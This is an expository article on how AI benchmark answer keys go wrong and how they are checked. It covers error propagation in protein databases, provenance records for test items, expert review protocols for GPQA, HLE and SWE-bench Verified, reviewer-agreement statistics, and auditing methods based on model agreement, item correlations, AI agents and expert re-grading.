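An evidence code shows the type of evidence but not its strength, so a careful experiment with many repetitions can have the same code as a single hurried one. The "reviewed" label on Swiss-Prot entries is even vaguer. By UniProt's count, only 21.2% of these entries have protein-level evidence that the protein exists, and curators rely on genetic or more indirect evidence for the rest. The label "expert-validated" on a benchmark is similarly vague. Without a code for each claim, it can mean that someone repeated the calculation or that someone found the answer plausible.

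### How wrong descriptions spread

Schnoes, Brown and colleagues (2009), in *Annotation Error in Public Databases*, measured how often protein databases list the wrong function for an enzyme. They collected 7,255 sequences that four databases had assigned to 37 enzyme families, all of which laboratories had studied in detail. They put each sequence through four tests, including whether it had the amino acids that the reaction requires, and counted it as wrongly described if it failed any of them.

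The families belong to six larger groups, or superfamilies. In the three databases that depend mostly on automatic descriptions, average error rates ranged from about 5% to 63% across the superfamilies. In Swiss-Prot, the rates were zero or very close to zero for four of the six superfamilies. For 10 of the 37 families, more than 80% of the descriptions in at least one database were wrong.

To test the method, Schnoes and colleagues searched the literature on 1,155 sequences they had marked as wrong and found contrary experimental evidence for only six. Later experiments on 27 other proteins agreed with their classification in 26 cases.

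Curation probably doesn't fully explain Swiss-Prot's low error rates, because Swiss-Prot concentrates on the proteins that scientists know best. In one superfamily, the terpene cyclases, Swiss-Prot's error rate was 4%, compared with 3% to 8% in the other databases. The 37 families were also harder than average to tell apart, so the rates don't apply to proteins in general.

In most of the errors, the evidence did not entail the description. In GenBank NR, one of the automatic databases, 85% of the wrong descriptions were more specific than the evidence allowed. Typically, a sequence clearly belonged to a superfamily but was assigned the function of one family within it.

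Other submitters then copied the mistakes. One protein in NR is labeled mandelate racemase, although its sequence fits another enzyme, fuconate dehydratase, much better. Eleven very similar sequences have the same label, probably because submitters copied it. A user who searches the database sees twelve entries that agree, but they may all come from a single bad guess. Among sequences submitted to NR for the 37 families, the share with wrong descriptions rose from almost none in 1993 to about 40% by 2005.

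NR didn't record how submitters had arrived at their descriptions, so Schnoes and colleagues could only infer the copying from the pattern of similar sequences. The missing record also made corrections almost impossible to pass on. When the team later rechecked 111 of the wrong entries, 96% still had the same description. Swiss-Prot also had a few persistent errors, such as listing a soybean protein as the enzyme glyoxalase I even though a published experiment had identified it as a glutathione transferase.

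A later laboratory study suggests that errors can be just as common where less is known. *Experimental and computational investigation of enzyme functional annotations uncovers misannotation* tested 122 sequences from one enzyme class and inferred that at least 78% of the sequences in that class may be wrongly described.

Wrong answer keys spread in much the same way when benchmarks adapt older datasets. A citation for each claim would help maintainers find the copied errors.

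### What citations can't fix

An answer can cite its source accurately and still be wrong because the source is wrong. *Key challenges for the creation and maintenance of specialist protein resources* gives the example of lysozyme, an enzyme in tears and egg white that breaks down the walls of bacteria. For decades, biochemists believed the reaction involved a short-lived pair of ions, and they revised this account only in 2001. An exam question from 1990 could have cited any good textbook for the old mechanism. The citation's date would help a maintainer find the questions that need rechecking.

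Journals also retract papers, sometimes years after publication, so somebody has to keep checking a dataset's citations after its release. The record should include the date of the last check.

Circular sources are hard to spot. Suppose a question writer takes an answer from a website, and another site later copies it from the published benchmark. A reviewer who searches for the answer will find two sources that agree. Counting papers doesn't solve this, because ten review articles may all rely on one experiment. The reviewer has to follow the citations back until they reach an observation or a calculation, or can't trace the answer any further.

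Requiring a published source for every answer would exclude the HLE questions based on unpublished knowledge that Phan and colleagues describe, which may be among the best tests of real expertise. Zhai and colleagues left 689 HLE items in their uncertain set and accepted the lack of an authoritative reference as one reason for placing an item there. An item without such a reference can still be useful if the record labels its answer as expert judgment and a second specialist has independently reached the same answer. Users can then decide whether to include it in a score.

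### A worked item record

The granzyme A entry has enough detail for a complete example. The question could be "How many amino acids are there in the mature chain of human granzyme A, isoform alpha?" The reference answer is 234, the number left after cells make a longer chain and cut pieces off its front end.

The evidence for where the mature chain begins comes from three groups, led by Poe, Hameed and Kraehenbuhl, who each sequenced the start of the purified protein in 1988. The UniProt entry is P12544, version 199, dated December 11, 2019.

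| Claim | Type of evidence | Source and passage | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full chain has 262 amino acids | Curated database entry, based on DNA and RNA sequencing | P12544, version 199, first line: "262 AA" | Ruike and colleagues (2007) report different amino acids at several positions, but the length is the same |
| The mature chain starts at position 29 | Experiment | Poe, Hameed and Kraehenbuhl (all 1988), listed in P12544 as protein sequences starting at 29 | None in the entry |
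| Cells remove nothing from the far end | Curators' statement with no evidence code | P12544, version 199, "chain" line: 29 to 262 | None in the entry |
| 262 − 28 = 234 | Computation | The subtraction itself | None |
| "Mature" means after the removal of both front pieces | Expert judgment | Item author's signed and dated note | Someone might remove only the first piece, of 26 amino acids, and answer 236 |

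These rows are added to the item's original fields, such as author, date and license. The question specifies isoform alpha because the entry also describes isoform beta, whose chain begins differently.

The citations for position 29 are still second-hand because they rely on UniProt's summary of the three papers. A reviewer should open at least one of those papers and copy the relevant sentence into the record. The claim about the far end of the chain needs more work, since the answer depends on it and the entry cites nothing for it. The question needs to change because of the last row. It could say "after removal of the signal and activation peptides", which would rule out 236.

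## Expert review before release

The word "mature" in the granzyme A question allows two answers, 234 and 236. The author probably won't notice the ambiguity because they wrote the question with 234 in mind. Expert review catches such problems by giving the question to qualified people who don't know what the author meant.

### A review protocol step by step

The organizers first choose reviewers and check that they can do the work. A degree is easy to verify but is weak evidence that someone can spot a flawed item. A trial on items with known flaws tests that ability directly. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes such a test, which prospective reviewers had to pass and which was based on 50 coding tasks that OpenAI's engineers had carefully labeled themselves. Organizers can also add known flawed items to later batches, without telling reviewers, to see how many each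 one catches.

The next steps depend on hiding the answer key from reviewers. *FinEval-KR* (2025), which describes a financial reasoning benchmark, divides them into stages. Experts first saw only the question and a list of the knowledge it tests. They checked that the scenario was realistic, that the numbers were plausible and that there was a single definite answer. They then solved the problem on their own before seeing the dataset's answer and worked solution and comparing them with theirs.

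This order matters because knowing the answer influences how people read the question. A reviewer who sees "234" first will probably interpret "mature" to fit that number, while one who works blind may write 236. The mismatch shows that "mature" is ambiguous.

A mismatch between a reviewer's blind choice and the key doesn't prove that the key is wrong. Each item in *Tampered ML* (2026) pairs the design of a machine-learning experiment with a tampered version. Before learning which was which, reviewers picked the original in 123 of 210 items, picked the tampered version in 73 and called 14 unclear. The sample deliberately included many hard items, and the reviewers' main task came after the reveal. Still, discarding every item where reviewers didn't pick the original would have removed 41% of them. It makes more sense to treat a mismatch as a reason for the reviewer and the item's author to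 compare their reasoning.

Reviewers then score the item with a written rubric, so that two people who notice the same flaw grade it the same way. The question, the answer and the grader need separate scores, because an item with an interesting question and a wrong answer can still get a high overall score.

The author revises the item, and someone who hasn't seen the earlier version reviews the new one, because revisions can introduce new errors. The second reviewer of the granzyme question would see "after removal of the signal and activation peptides" and should arrive at 234. Zhai and colleagues, who repaired many HLE items, checked after each repair that the new answer was correct and that the new reasoning led to it.

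Finally, a named person approves or rejects the item. The organizers should decide in advance what happens if the author and a reviewer can't agree. *FrontierScience* (2026), a set of difficult science questions from OpenAI, discarded the question in such cases. Each short-answer question had at least one independent review. Each open-ended question had at least two, because these are graded with rubrics, which are less precise. Experts in each field then went through the whole set. Zhai and colleagues justify discarding doubtful items on the grounds that a flawed item biases the scores, while losing a sound one mostly reduces coverage.

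### Three designs compared

GPQA, HLE and SWE-bench Verified each used part of this protocol.

| | GPQA (2023) | HLE (2025) | SWE-bench Verified (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers per item | Two experts and three skilled non-experts | One to three, then a second round | Three engineers |
| Did reviewers solve the item? | Yes, without the key | Not required | No, they judged the issue and its tests |
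| Rule for keeping an item | For the Diamond subset, experts right and most non-experts wrong | Good scores and an organizer's approval | No severe label from any reviewer |
| Items kept | 448, of which 198 are in Diamond | 2,500 public, plus a private set | 500 of 1,699 |

In 2023, David Rein and colleagues released GPQA, a set of four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry. After a specialist wrote a question, a second specialist in the field answered it and commented on it. The writer could then revise the question before a third specialist tried it. Three skilled people from other fields also tried it, with unrestricted web access. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that the non-experts averaged more than 30 minutes per question and got 34% right, compared with 25% for guessing. The experts got 65% right.

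The non-experts' failures show that the answers are hard to look up but, like the models' failures on HLE, they are no evidence that the keys are correct. The evidence for the keys comes from the experts, whose answers matched them 65% of the time. In about a quarter of the other cases, the expert later recognized a clear mistake of their own. Counting these cases as agreement raises the rate to 74% (0.65 + 0.25 × 0.35). Up to 26% of the questions could therefore be flawed, though the experts probably made other mistakes that they didn't recognize.

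The Diamond subset should have a much smaller share of wrong keys. Suppose that a fifth of all keys are wrong, and that an expert matches a sound key 80% of the time and a wrong one 15% of the time. Experts would then match the key on 67% of questions, close to the real figure. Questions with sound keys that both experts matched would make up 0.8 × 0.8² = 51.2% of all questions, and those with wrong keys 0.2 × 0.15² = 0.45%, so fewer than 1% of the questions that pass would have wrong keys. If the two experts always had the same misconceptions, that share would be between 5% and 6%. Diamond also admitted a question if one expert was right and the other had made a clear mistake.

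Readers found faults in GPQA after its release. One physics question refers to the "Kraus operators" of a quantum state, although these operators describe a channel, the process that changes the state. The last expert to review the question had pointed this out, but GPQA allowed only one revision, after the first expert's review, so the wording stayed. Specialists could still work out the intended option by elimination.

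Humanity's Last Exam had about 13,000 questions to review. Phan and colleagues reproduce the instructions for reviewers, who needed a graduate degree in their field. Reviewers first trained on the rubric and looked at ten or more examples that the organizers had reviewed. They then scored questions from 0 to 5 and wrote feedback for the contributors. The organizers chose the most thorough reviewers to score the questions again in a second round, where they could see the earlier feedback. The organizers then made the final decision.

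The instructions estimated three to five minutes per question and set the five-minute limit that Ríos criticized. They also allowed reviewers who lacked the relevant knowledge to skip checking whether the answer made sense. The numbered scores in the first-round rubric mostly describe how difficult a question is and how much revision it needs, and only a separate "unsure" option mentions doubt about the answer. A reviewer could therefore follow the instructions exactly and give a high score to a question with a wrong answer key.

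At four minutes per question, reviewing 13,000 questions once takes under 900 hours. Full checks at one hour per question would have taken 13,000 hours. The shorter reviews probably reduced accuracy, as later disputes over HLE's biology and chemistry answers suggest. After the release, the organizers recruited students to solve a sample of the questions in full.

To build SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI hired 93 Python developers to label 1,699 random tasks from SWE-bench. The developers didn't necessarily know the codebases, but had time to study them. Three developers independently rated each task from 0 to 3 on how vague the issue was and on whether the tests would reject valid solutions. OpenAI used the most severe of the three ratings and removed any task rated 2 or 3, or with another major problem.

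This screening removed 68.3% of the tasks. The developers had flagged 61.1% for unfair tests and 38.3% for vague descriptions, with considerable overlap. In OpenAI's example of unfair tests, from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, the tests require the exact wording of a warning that the issue doesn't mention, which makes them as narrow as those in the Pylint case. OpenAI kept as many of the longest tasks as possible from the 540 or so that were left and filled the remaining places at random. GPT-4o's best score was 33.2% on the new set, up from 16% on the original. Some of the increase came from a shift toward easier tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty.

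Even this screening missed serious flaws in about 82 of the 500 tasks, according to OpenAI's 2026 audit. A likely reason is that reviewers have to imagine correct solutions that differ from the developer's, which is difficult without trying to solve the task.

### How many flaws get through

If k reviewers work independently and each catches a flaw with probability d, they all miss it with probability (1 − d)^k. With d = 0.6 and k = 3, that is 0.4³ = 0.064, so 6.4% of flaws get through.

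The 6.4% estimate is optimistic because some flaws are harder to see than others. Suppose that a tenth of flaws are impossible to find in the time allowed, perhaps because they require an hour of calculation. The reviewers miss all of these and 6.4% of the rest, for a total of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.064 = 0.158, about 16%. With ten reviewers, the total would still be just over 10%. At that point it is better to give one reviewer an hour than to hire more reviewers for five minutes each.

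SWE-bench Verified allows a rough estimate of the share of flawed tasks that reviewers miss. The screening removed about 1,160 tasks. If the 82 flawed tasks found in a later audit are typical of everything that passed, about 88 flawed tasks got through. The reviewers therefore missed 7% of the flawed tasks if all the removed tasks were really flawed, or 13% if only half were. Both figures are minimums because the audit covered only tasks that o3 had trouble with.

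Reviewers also flag sound items by mistake, so organizers have to decide how many flags are enough to remove an item. The next table assumes three independent reviewers who each catch 60% of flawed items and wrongly flag 10% of sound ones.

| Remove an item if | Flawed items removed | Sound items removed |
|---|---|---|
| Any reviewer flags it | 94% | 27% |
| At least two flag it | 65% | 3% |
| All three flag it | 22% | 0.1% |

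OpenAI chose the rule in the top row and acknowledged that it probably removed too many tasks. That loss was acceptable because OpenAI had more than three times as many tasks as it needed. Organizers of a benchmark with 100 expensive commissioned questions can't give up 27 sound ones so easily, so they would do better to investigate each flag.

*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) measured the same tradeoff with AI models as reviewers. Two models checked whether a coding task's tests required details that the task description left unspecified. On tasks with known labels, one model alone caught 94% of the flawed tasks but also flagged 18% of the sound ones. When both models had to agree, they caught 89% of the flawed tasks and flagged 4% of the sound ones.

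### What agreement between reviewers shows

Dataset papers usually report how often reviewers agree, but raw agreement is misleading when flaws are rare. Suppose two reviewers check 100 items. Both pass 85 and both flag 5. Each also flags another 5 that the other passes. They agree on 90% of the items, but because each reviewer passes 90%, they would still agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% if they assigned their flags at random.

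Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With observed agreement p_o and chance agreement p_e, it is:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here, κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44, on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The low value reflects a real problem, since both reviewers flagged only 5 of the 15 items that at least one of them flagged. If each had flagged half of the items, the same 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.80.

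Kappa values from different datasets are hard to compare. Aggarwal and Hu's two models agreed on 91% of their test tasks, with a kappa of 0.82, but more than half of those tasks were known to be flawed. On all of SWE-bench Verified, where the models flagged 23% of the tasks, kappa was 0.61.

The choice of agreement statistic matters too. For *MTBBench* (2025), a benchmark of decisions in cancer care, ten experts rated 45 questions as good, in need of minor rewording, or inappropriate. The paper reports seven measures of their agreement, ranging from 0.79 to 0.94. Reporting only the highest would make the same ratings look much more reassuring than reporting only the lowest.

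Reviewers who agree can still share a mistake. When Aggarwal and Hu showed their models the developer's fix, agreement (kappa) rose from 0.78 to 0.87, but the models' accuracy did not change measurably. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) reused human labels from SWE-bench and a similar dataset, keeping only the tasks on which all annotators had agreed. The researchers still had to check the labels by hand and remove typical annotation errors.

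### Estimating reviewers' accuracy without an answer key

An organizer usually has no list of the true flaws from which to calculate d. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate each reviewer's accuracy using only how the reviewers' judgments agree, and applied it to anesthetists' assessments of patients.

A simplified version shows why this is possible. Assume that reviewers make mistakes independently, and that each is equally accurate on sound and flawed items. Two reviewers with accuracies p and q agree when both are right or both are wrong, and it follows that:

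2 × (agreement rate) − 1 = (2p − 1)(2q − 1)

Suppose that reviewers A and B agree on 74% of items, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. The left side is then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the two values that involve A and dividing by the one that doesn't gives (2p − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64 for A. So 2p − 1 = 0.8, and A is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for B and 70% for C. (The equations would also fit if all three were usually wrong, so the method has to assume that they do better than chance.)

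Dawid and Skene's full method estimates how often each reviewer misses a flawed item and how often they flag a sound one, instead of assuming that all reviewers are equally accurate. It first treats the majority vote on each item as correct and calculates each reviewer's error rates against it. It then uses those rates to calculate the probability that each item is flawed, giving more weight to more accurate reviewers. It recalculates the error rates from these probabilities and repeats the two steps until the estimates stabilize.

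The estimated weights can change decisions. If A flags an item that B and C pass, a simple majority vote passes it. But with the accuracies above, and if flawed and sound items are equally common, the item has a 49% chance of being flawed, so it deserves another review.

The method depends on reviewers making their mistakes independently. If A, B and C share a misconception, their agreement will make them look more accurate than they are. The method also can't detect flaws that every reviewer misses, so organizers still need a few items with known flaws.

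### Recording who is qualified

MLCommons, a nonprofit that runs benchmarks for the AI industry, is building a system that records each contributor's qualifications. Contracted suppliers wrote the 24,000 prompts in the first version of AILuminate, its safety benchmark. The new system will open the work to MLCommons staff, volunteers from member organizations, authenticated members of the public and hired specialists. Every contributor will go through a documented qualification process, and MLCommons will record their status at each step. Each prompt will carry a record of who wrote it, when and how they wrote it, and why MLCommons included it.

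MLCommons also plans to send qualified human reviewers the cases that an AI grader can't judge with confidence. It will publish the share of prompts that such reviewers have validated and track it across the benchmark's 12 hazard categories. Users could then see, for example, that reviewers had validated most prompts in one category but few in another.

MLCommons was still building the first parts of the system during 2026 and had left the detailed qualification rules for a later paper, so it's too early to know whether the system catches more flaws. Its value will depend partly on how MLCommons defines "qualified". Users could roughly estimate d from a record that a reviewer passed a test with known flawed items, but not from a record that the reviewer uploaded a diploma. Either record would help with later corrections, because MLCommons could find everything approved by a reviewer who turned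 out to be careless.

### Experts who work with AI

Expert time is the main expense in all of these designs. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* puts human annotation at about $100 and 1.05 hours per coding task. GPQA cost about $120,000 to produce. Dataset makers therefore increasingly have AI write drafts or look for flaws.

*A Multi-Task, Multi-Discipline Benchmark for Evaluating Large Language Models* (Gaben, Sbahi and colleagues, 2026) describes 3,465 questions about classical Islamic scholarship. A researcher chose passages from 35 works and had Gemini 2.5 Pro draft questions from them. She discarded unsuitable drafts and edited the rest, and three professors reviewed the results in their areas of expertise. The team then tested several AI models on the questions and selected 462 to recheck, for reasons such as low scores from leading models or disagreement between two AI graders.

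The experts left 350 of these unchanged and corrected 112, including 12 multiple-choice questions with the wrong option marked as correct. All 112 had already been through the professors' review. The corrected questions make up 3.2% of the dataset, but the true share of flawed questions could be higher because the recheck did not cover the other 3,003. Gaben and colleagues call the questions "expert-written", although they disclose that Gemini helped draft them. The distinction matters because they also test a later Gemini model on the questions.

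AI tools can also make reviewers less independent. For *SWE-QA* (2025), a benchmark of questions about codebases, two experts separately answered each question using AI coding tools, and a third joined them if they disagreed. If both experts had relied on the same model, they could have repeated its error, and the third expert would not have joined them.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* compares two reviews of the same 286 tasks, which an automated filter had flagged among the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a successor to SWE-bench Verified. In one review, AI agents investigated the tasks and a researcher made the final decision on each. In the other, five engineers judged each task before they saw the AI analysis. The agents and the researcher found 200 broken tasks, and the engineers found 249. The engineers were more than twice as likely to say that a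 task's main problem was tests that let incomplete solutions pass. Neither group examined the other 445 tasks, so the comparison can't show how many flaws the filter missed.

Imperfect AI review can still be useful, especially for training data, where having people check every item would cost too much. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* describes an AI reviewer that learned from earlier human labels and filtered 5,000 coding tasks. A model trained on the filtered data solved 66.2% of SWE-bench Verified and beat a model trained on the unfiltered data by 21.7%.

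### Certified reference materials

Laboratories also need trustworthy answers. A lab that measures lead in food buys a certified reference material, such as a bottle of powdered liver with a known lead content, to check that its instruments are accurate. The lab measures the powder and compares its result with the value on the certificate.

The producer mixes a large batch of the powder, divides it into bottles and measures some of them to see how much they differ. It also stores bottles under various conditions to learn how quickly the contents change. Several laboratories then measure the lead independently, preferably with different methods, because different methods are unlikely to share the same error.

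Suppose five laboratories report 4.8, 4.9, 5.0, 5.1 and 5.2 milligrams per kilogram. The mean is 5.0, with a standard error of 0.07. The producer allows a further 0.06 for differences between bottles and 0.04 for changes in storage. Independent uncertainties combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives 0.10. The producer conventionally doubles this, so the certificate lists a value of 5.0 ± 0.2 and an expiry date.

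The value must also be traceable. Each laboratory calibrates its balance with weights that another laboratory has checked against better weights, and so on up to the definition of the kilogram. Every step has a stated uncertainty. A user who doubts the 5.0 can trace it back and ask about any step.

The makers of an AI dataset could copy parts of this by having experts reach each answer independently and by different routes, such as a calculation and a literature search. They could also publish an uncertainty for the dataset as a whole. If specialists fully solved a random sample of 400 items and found 8 flawed, the certificate could state that 2% of items are flawed, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 4%. An expiry date would suit questions in fields where knowledge changes quickly.

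Other parts of quality control for bottled reference materials don't transfer to questions. Bottles from a well-mixed batch are nearly identical, so measuring ten of them gives a good estimate for the rest. Questions differ from one another, so checking a sample can show roughly how many are flawed but not which ones. Experts' answers can't be averaged either, because if three experts choose B and two choose D, there is no meaningful midpoint.

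The biggest difference is traceability. The correct diagnosis of a rare disease or the best reading of a medieval text can't be traced to a measurement standard. The evidence for such answers ends with an observation, an argument or an expert's judgment, and specialists may disagree about how much weight it deserves. Some numerical items are exceptions. The melting point of gallium, 29.7646 °C, is a defining fixed point of the international temperature scale, so the answer key for a question about it can be as traceable as any laboratory standard.

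## Auditing data that is already published

MMLU has about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects. If an expert needed 15 minutes for each, checking them all once would take 3,500 hours. Auditors usually start with a faster method to pick out suspect items, and experts check only those. The choice of method affects which flaws they find.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What it tends to miss |
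|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement against the key | Answers from several strong models | Items where the models agree on an answer that isn't the key | Wrong keys that even one model matches |
| Item statistics | Right-or-wrong results from dozens of models | Items ranked by how suspicious their results look | Items that every model passes or every model fails |
| AI agents | The task's text, files and tests, sometimes with recorded attempts | Descriptions of defects, with evidence | Unwritten conventions of a specialist field |
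| Expert re-grading | Items, keys, model responses and many hours of specialists' time | A verdict on each item, and often a repair | Flaws in items that nobody sent to the experts |

### When strong models agree against the key

In the study that found the faulty GDP question, Yue and Vance used the simplest method. They gave 5,406 MMLU questions to twelve models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and picked out those where all twelve chose the same answer and it differed from the key. EconoTimes reports that there were 69. The key was wrong on 63 of them and the other six are unresolved, so the key was wrong in at least 91% of these cases. The models' answer was right on 61 of the 63. Of the remaining two questions, one had no fully correct option, and experts chose a different option for the other.

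The method is much worse at finding every error. An earlier expert review, MMLU-Redux, had corrected the keys of 85 of the questions, and all twelve models gave answers that differed from the original key on only 34 of them. The method missed the other 51 because a single model matching the wrong key, for whatever reason, breaks the unanimity.

These figures also give a rough estimate of the total number of wrong keys. If the models catch 40% of all wrong keys (34 of 85), the 63 they caught imply about 158, or 2.9% of the questions. Biologists estimate fish populations in the same way, from the share of tagged fish in a second catch. The real total is probably higher. Errors that are obvious to experts are likely to be obvious to models too, so the models may catch well below 40% of the errors that the experts overlooked.

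Auditors can catch more errors by requiring fewer models to agree, but then more of the objections are mistaken. In a follow-up audit of their medical questions, Nananukul and Kejriwal showed Claude Opus 5.5 each question, its options and its key, but no other model's answer. Claude chose its own answer before rating the key. A second reviewer, instructed to defend the published key, re-examined every flag, and a flag stood only if this reviewer also rejected the key. Of the 136 flags, 125 stood. On 94 questions, all twelve models had missed the published answer and at least eight had agreed on the same alternative. Flags stood on 59 of these (63%), so the models may have shared a mistake on many of the rest.

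The audit also covered 445 questions on which the four leading models disagreed. Of the 60 flags upheld for these questions, 39 were for ambiguity, 15 for an equally defensible alternative answer, 4 for a wrong key and 2 for an outdated key. Disagreement between strong models therefore seems to be a better sign of an ambiguous question than of a wrong key.

Agreement between models is weaker evidence of an error in the answer key than it looks, because models tend to make the same mistakes. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) measured this on MMStar, a set of 1,500 questions about images. When two of its three models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time, compared with 26% to 27% if their errors had been unrelated. At these rates, if two models are both wrong on a tenth of the questions whose key is correct, they will agree on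 a wrong answer on about 7% of those questions, compared with under 3% if their errors were unrelated. The study found 134 questions where the models agreed on an answer that differed from the key, and calls them only "candidates" for correction.

Unanimous AI answers are wrong more often on hard questions. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) collected sets of eight AI answers to medical questions. On three standard benchmarks, between 13% and 22% of the unanimous answers were wrong, and on a harder one, MedXpertQA, 79% were. (These rates rely on the published answer keys, so some of the "wrong" answers may be right.) Instructing the models to play devil's advocate changed none of 746 unanimous answers. Giving them retrieved documents with contrary evidence overturned 14% to 27% of the wrong answers and only 3% to 6% of the correct ones. An auditor who wants a second opinion from a model should therefore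 give it evidence.

A developer can remove items based on AI models' verdicts, without any human check, if the rule is strict enough and the discarded items are public. *Jais 3* (2026), on a family of Arabic language models, used three AI judges to examine 15 benchmark sets and removed the 5.3% of items that all three flagged. One answer key gave the number of NATO members as 15, although the alliance now has 32. The discarded items were released along with the cleaned benchmarks, so others can check whether any were sound.

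### Statistics from many models' results

The next method needs no answers at all, only a table of which models got which items right. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, borrow it from psychometrics, the study of tests for people. They start from the usual practice of summarizing a model with one overall score, which makes sense only if the items all measure one underlying ability. Under that assumption, the probability that a model with ability θ answers an item of difficulty z correctly is:

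P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − z))

This is the Rasch model. The probability of a correct answer rises with θ for every item, so an AI model that gets one item right should be more likely to get any other item right, and no two items should be negatively correlated.

Suppose 80 models attempt two items. Ten get both right, 20 get only the first, 40 get only the second, and 10 get neither, so 30 models are right on the first item and 50 on the second. If the results were unrelated, about 19 models (30 × 50 / 80) would get both right. Only 10 do, so the correlation is negative. If the second item correlates positively with the rest of the test and the first doesn't, the first is more likely to be faulty.

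A wrong answer key can produce this pattern because the better models answer correctly and lose the point. A bad grader can also produce it. On a question in GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the grader accepted "$7" and rejected "$7.00", although the question itself wrote prices with two decimals. The pattern also appears in AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark, where a prompt in thick slang asks for a story about a scheming "South Asian bird tech entrepreneur" to test whether models will write a demeaning stereotype. Models that didn't know "bird" can mean a woman wrote about actual birds and scored better.

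To find flawed items in nine benchmarks, Truong and colleagues calculated each item's average correlation with the others in its benchmark, using results from 40 to 91 models. Reviewers, including two medical professionals and a native Thai speaker, then checked the 50 most suspicious items in each benchmark. On the benchmark where the method did best, 84% of those 50 items were flawed. In GSM8K, where earlier annotators had marked 88 of 997 questions as invalid, the reviewers found 16 more. The calculation takes about a minute for a benchmark of 1,000 questions.

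Revising a benchmark's questions can greatly change how models rank. According to the same paper, DeepSeek-R1 had the third-lowest score on GSM8K before an earlier team revised the questions and the second-highest afterward.

The 84% is a best-case figure for only the top of a list, so it can't be used to estimate how many flawed items a benchmark contains. The correlation method also can't detect flaws that make every model fail an item, because there is no variation to correlate. Those flaws are the easiest for the agreement method to find. The correlation method can also flag sound items. For example, a question about Thai grammar in a test that is mostly mathematics may favor models that are weak at mathematics, which alone could make its correlation with the other items negative.

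Results from similar models add little information. Truong and colleagues recommend using results from 60 to 80 models built by at least ten organizations, which new or expensive benchmarks rarely have.

### AI agents that inspect tasks

Coding and research tasks have many parts that need to fit together. An AI agent can open the files, compare the instructions with the tests, and look for mismatches.

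In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe BenchGuard, a tool they released in April 2026. It gives a model a task's instructions, reference solution, grading script and software environment together to check for defects. On ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks, it found 12 defects that the benchmark's makers confirmed. In one, the instructions specify a file of heart recordings sampled at 1,000 hertz, but the reference solution reads a file sampled at 100 hertz. In another, the instructions require each drug's chemical structure in a standard text code, but the grader checks for the name "Foscarnet". Several rounds of human review had missed both defects.

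The 12 defects can't show how much the tool misses, because the tool found them. To measure that, Tu and colleagues tested it on 50 bioinformatics tasks from another benchmark, BIXBench, in which independent experts had corrected 24 issues. The best single model found 13 of the 24. Five models together found 20 and partly identified three more. The whole audit cost under $15 and took less than 12 minutes, but it produced 383 findings for someone to read, or nearly eight per task.

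The experts and the models missed different things. The only issue all five models missed was an ambiguous "frequency ratio". The experts had not recorded that one reference solution silently drops two samples that the instructions never mention, but all five models noticed it. Tu and colleagues suggest that people who know a method well stop noticing its unstated steps.

In a larger project that followed in May, *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used an agent to audit 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The agent reported at least one major issue in 25.7% of the tasks. The share was lowest in mathematics, at 13.2%, and above 40% in medicine and safety. One typical defect was an instruction to inspect a project's history with a program missing from the task's environment.

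The 25.7% figure is based on reports, most of which nobody has confirmed. When people checked 56 of the major issues, drawn from 12 well-known benchmarks, they fully confirmed 73% and at least partly confirmed 91%.

Wang and colleagues' best evidence comes from Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Its maintainers had independently prepared fixes for 22 tasks. Excluding four routine changes, Wang's team counted 21 issues that the fixes addressed. The auditor found 14 of these and partly identified 3 more. It also flagged OpenAI's Pylint and SymPy examples as major issues without seeing OpenAI's post about them.

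For Terminal-Bench 2, the auditor could also read records of earlier attempts at the tasks, which helps because some defects appear only when the task runs. On the benchmarks that Wang and colleagues audited both with and without such records, agents that read only the task materials gave a major rating to an average of 53% of the tasks that received one when agents could also see the attempts.

### Experts who re-grade the answers

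Automatic methods leave the final decision to a subject expert. FutureHouse's audit of HLE relied on scientific papers as well as experts. In September 2026, Ansari, Sun and colleagues, a team of physicists led from Yale, published *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, a re-grading in which experts judged every selected case. The team wanted to know why models that physicists found useful in research did so badly on physics benchmarks.

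Physics PhD students reviewed the questions from four of six benchmarks on which OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had failed every attempt, 250 out of 502. They saw each question with its reference answer, the model's response and a preliminary AI review. They blamed the benchmark in 143 cases, the grader in 95 and the model in only 12.

One of the grader errors concerned the tension in a rope around three balls of weight P. The model answered P/(3√6) and the key was √6P/18. These are equal, but the benchmark's program compares how expressions are written, so it gave the model zero. One of the benchmark errors was in an HLE question that asks for the ratio of 1 − cos θ for two pairs of stars. The key was −√2, which is impossible because the cosine of an angle is never more than 1, so neither part of the ratio can be negative. The question's author made an arithmetic error in the last line, and the correct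 answer is 2 − √2.

Two students reviewed 196 of the questions and disagreed on 56 (28.6%). A third review settled those cases. In 34 of the 56, the students disagreed only about whether the benchmark or the grader was at fault. In the other 22, they disagreed about whether the model was at fault, and that is nearly twice the final count of 12 model errors.

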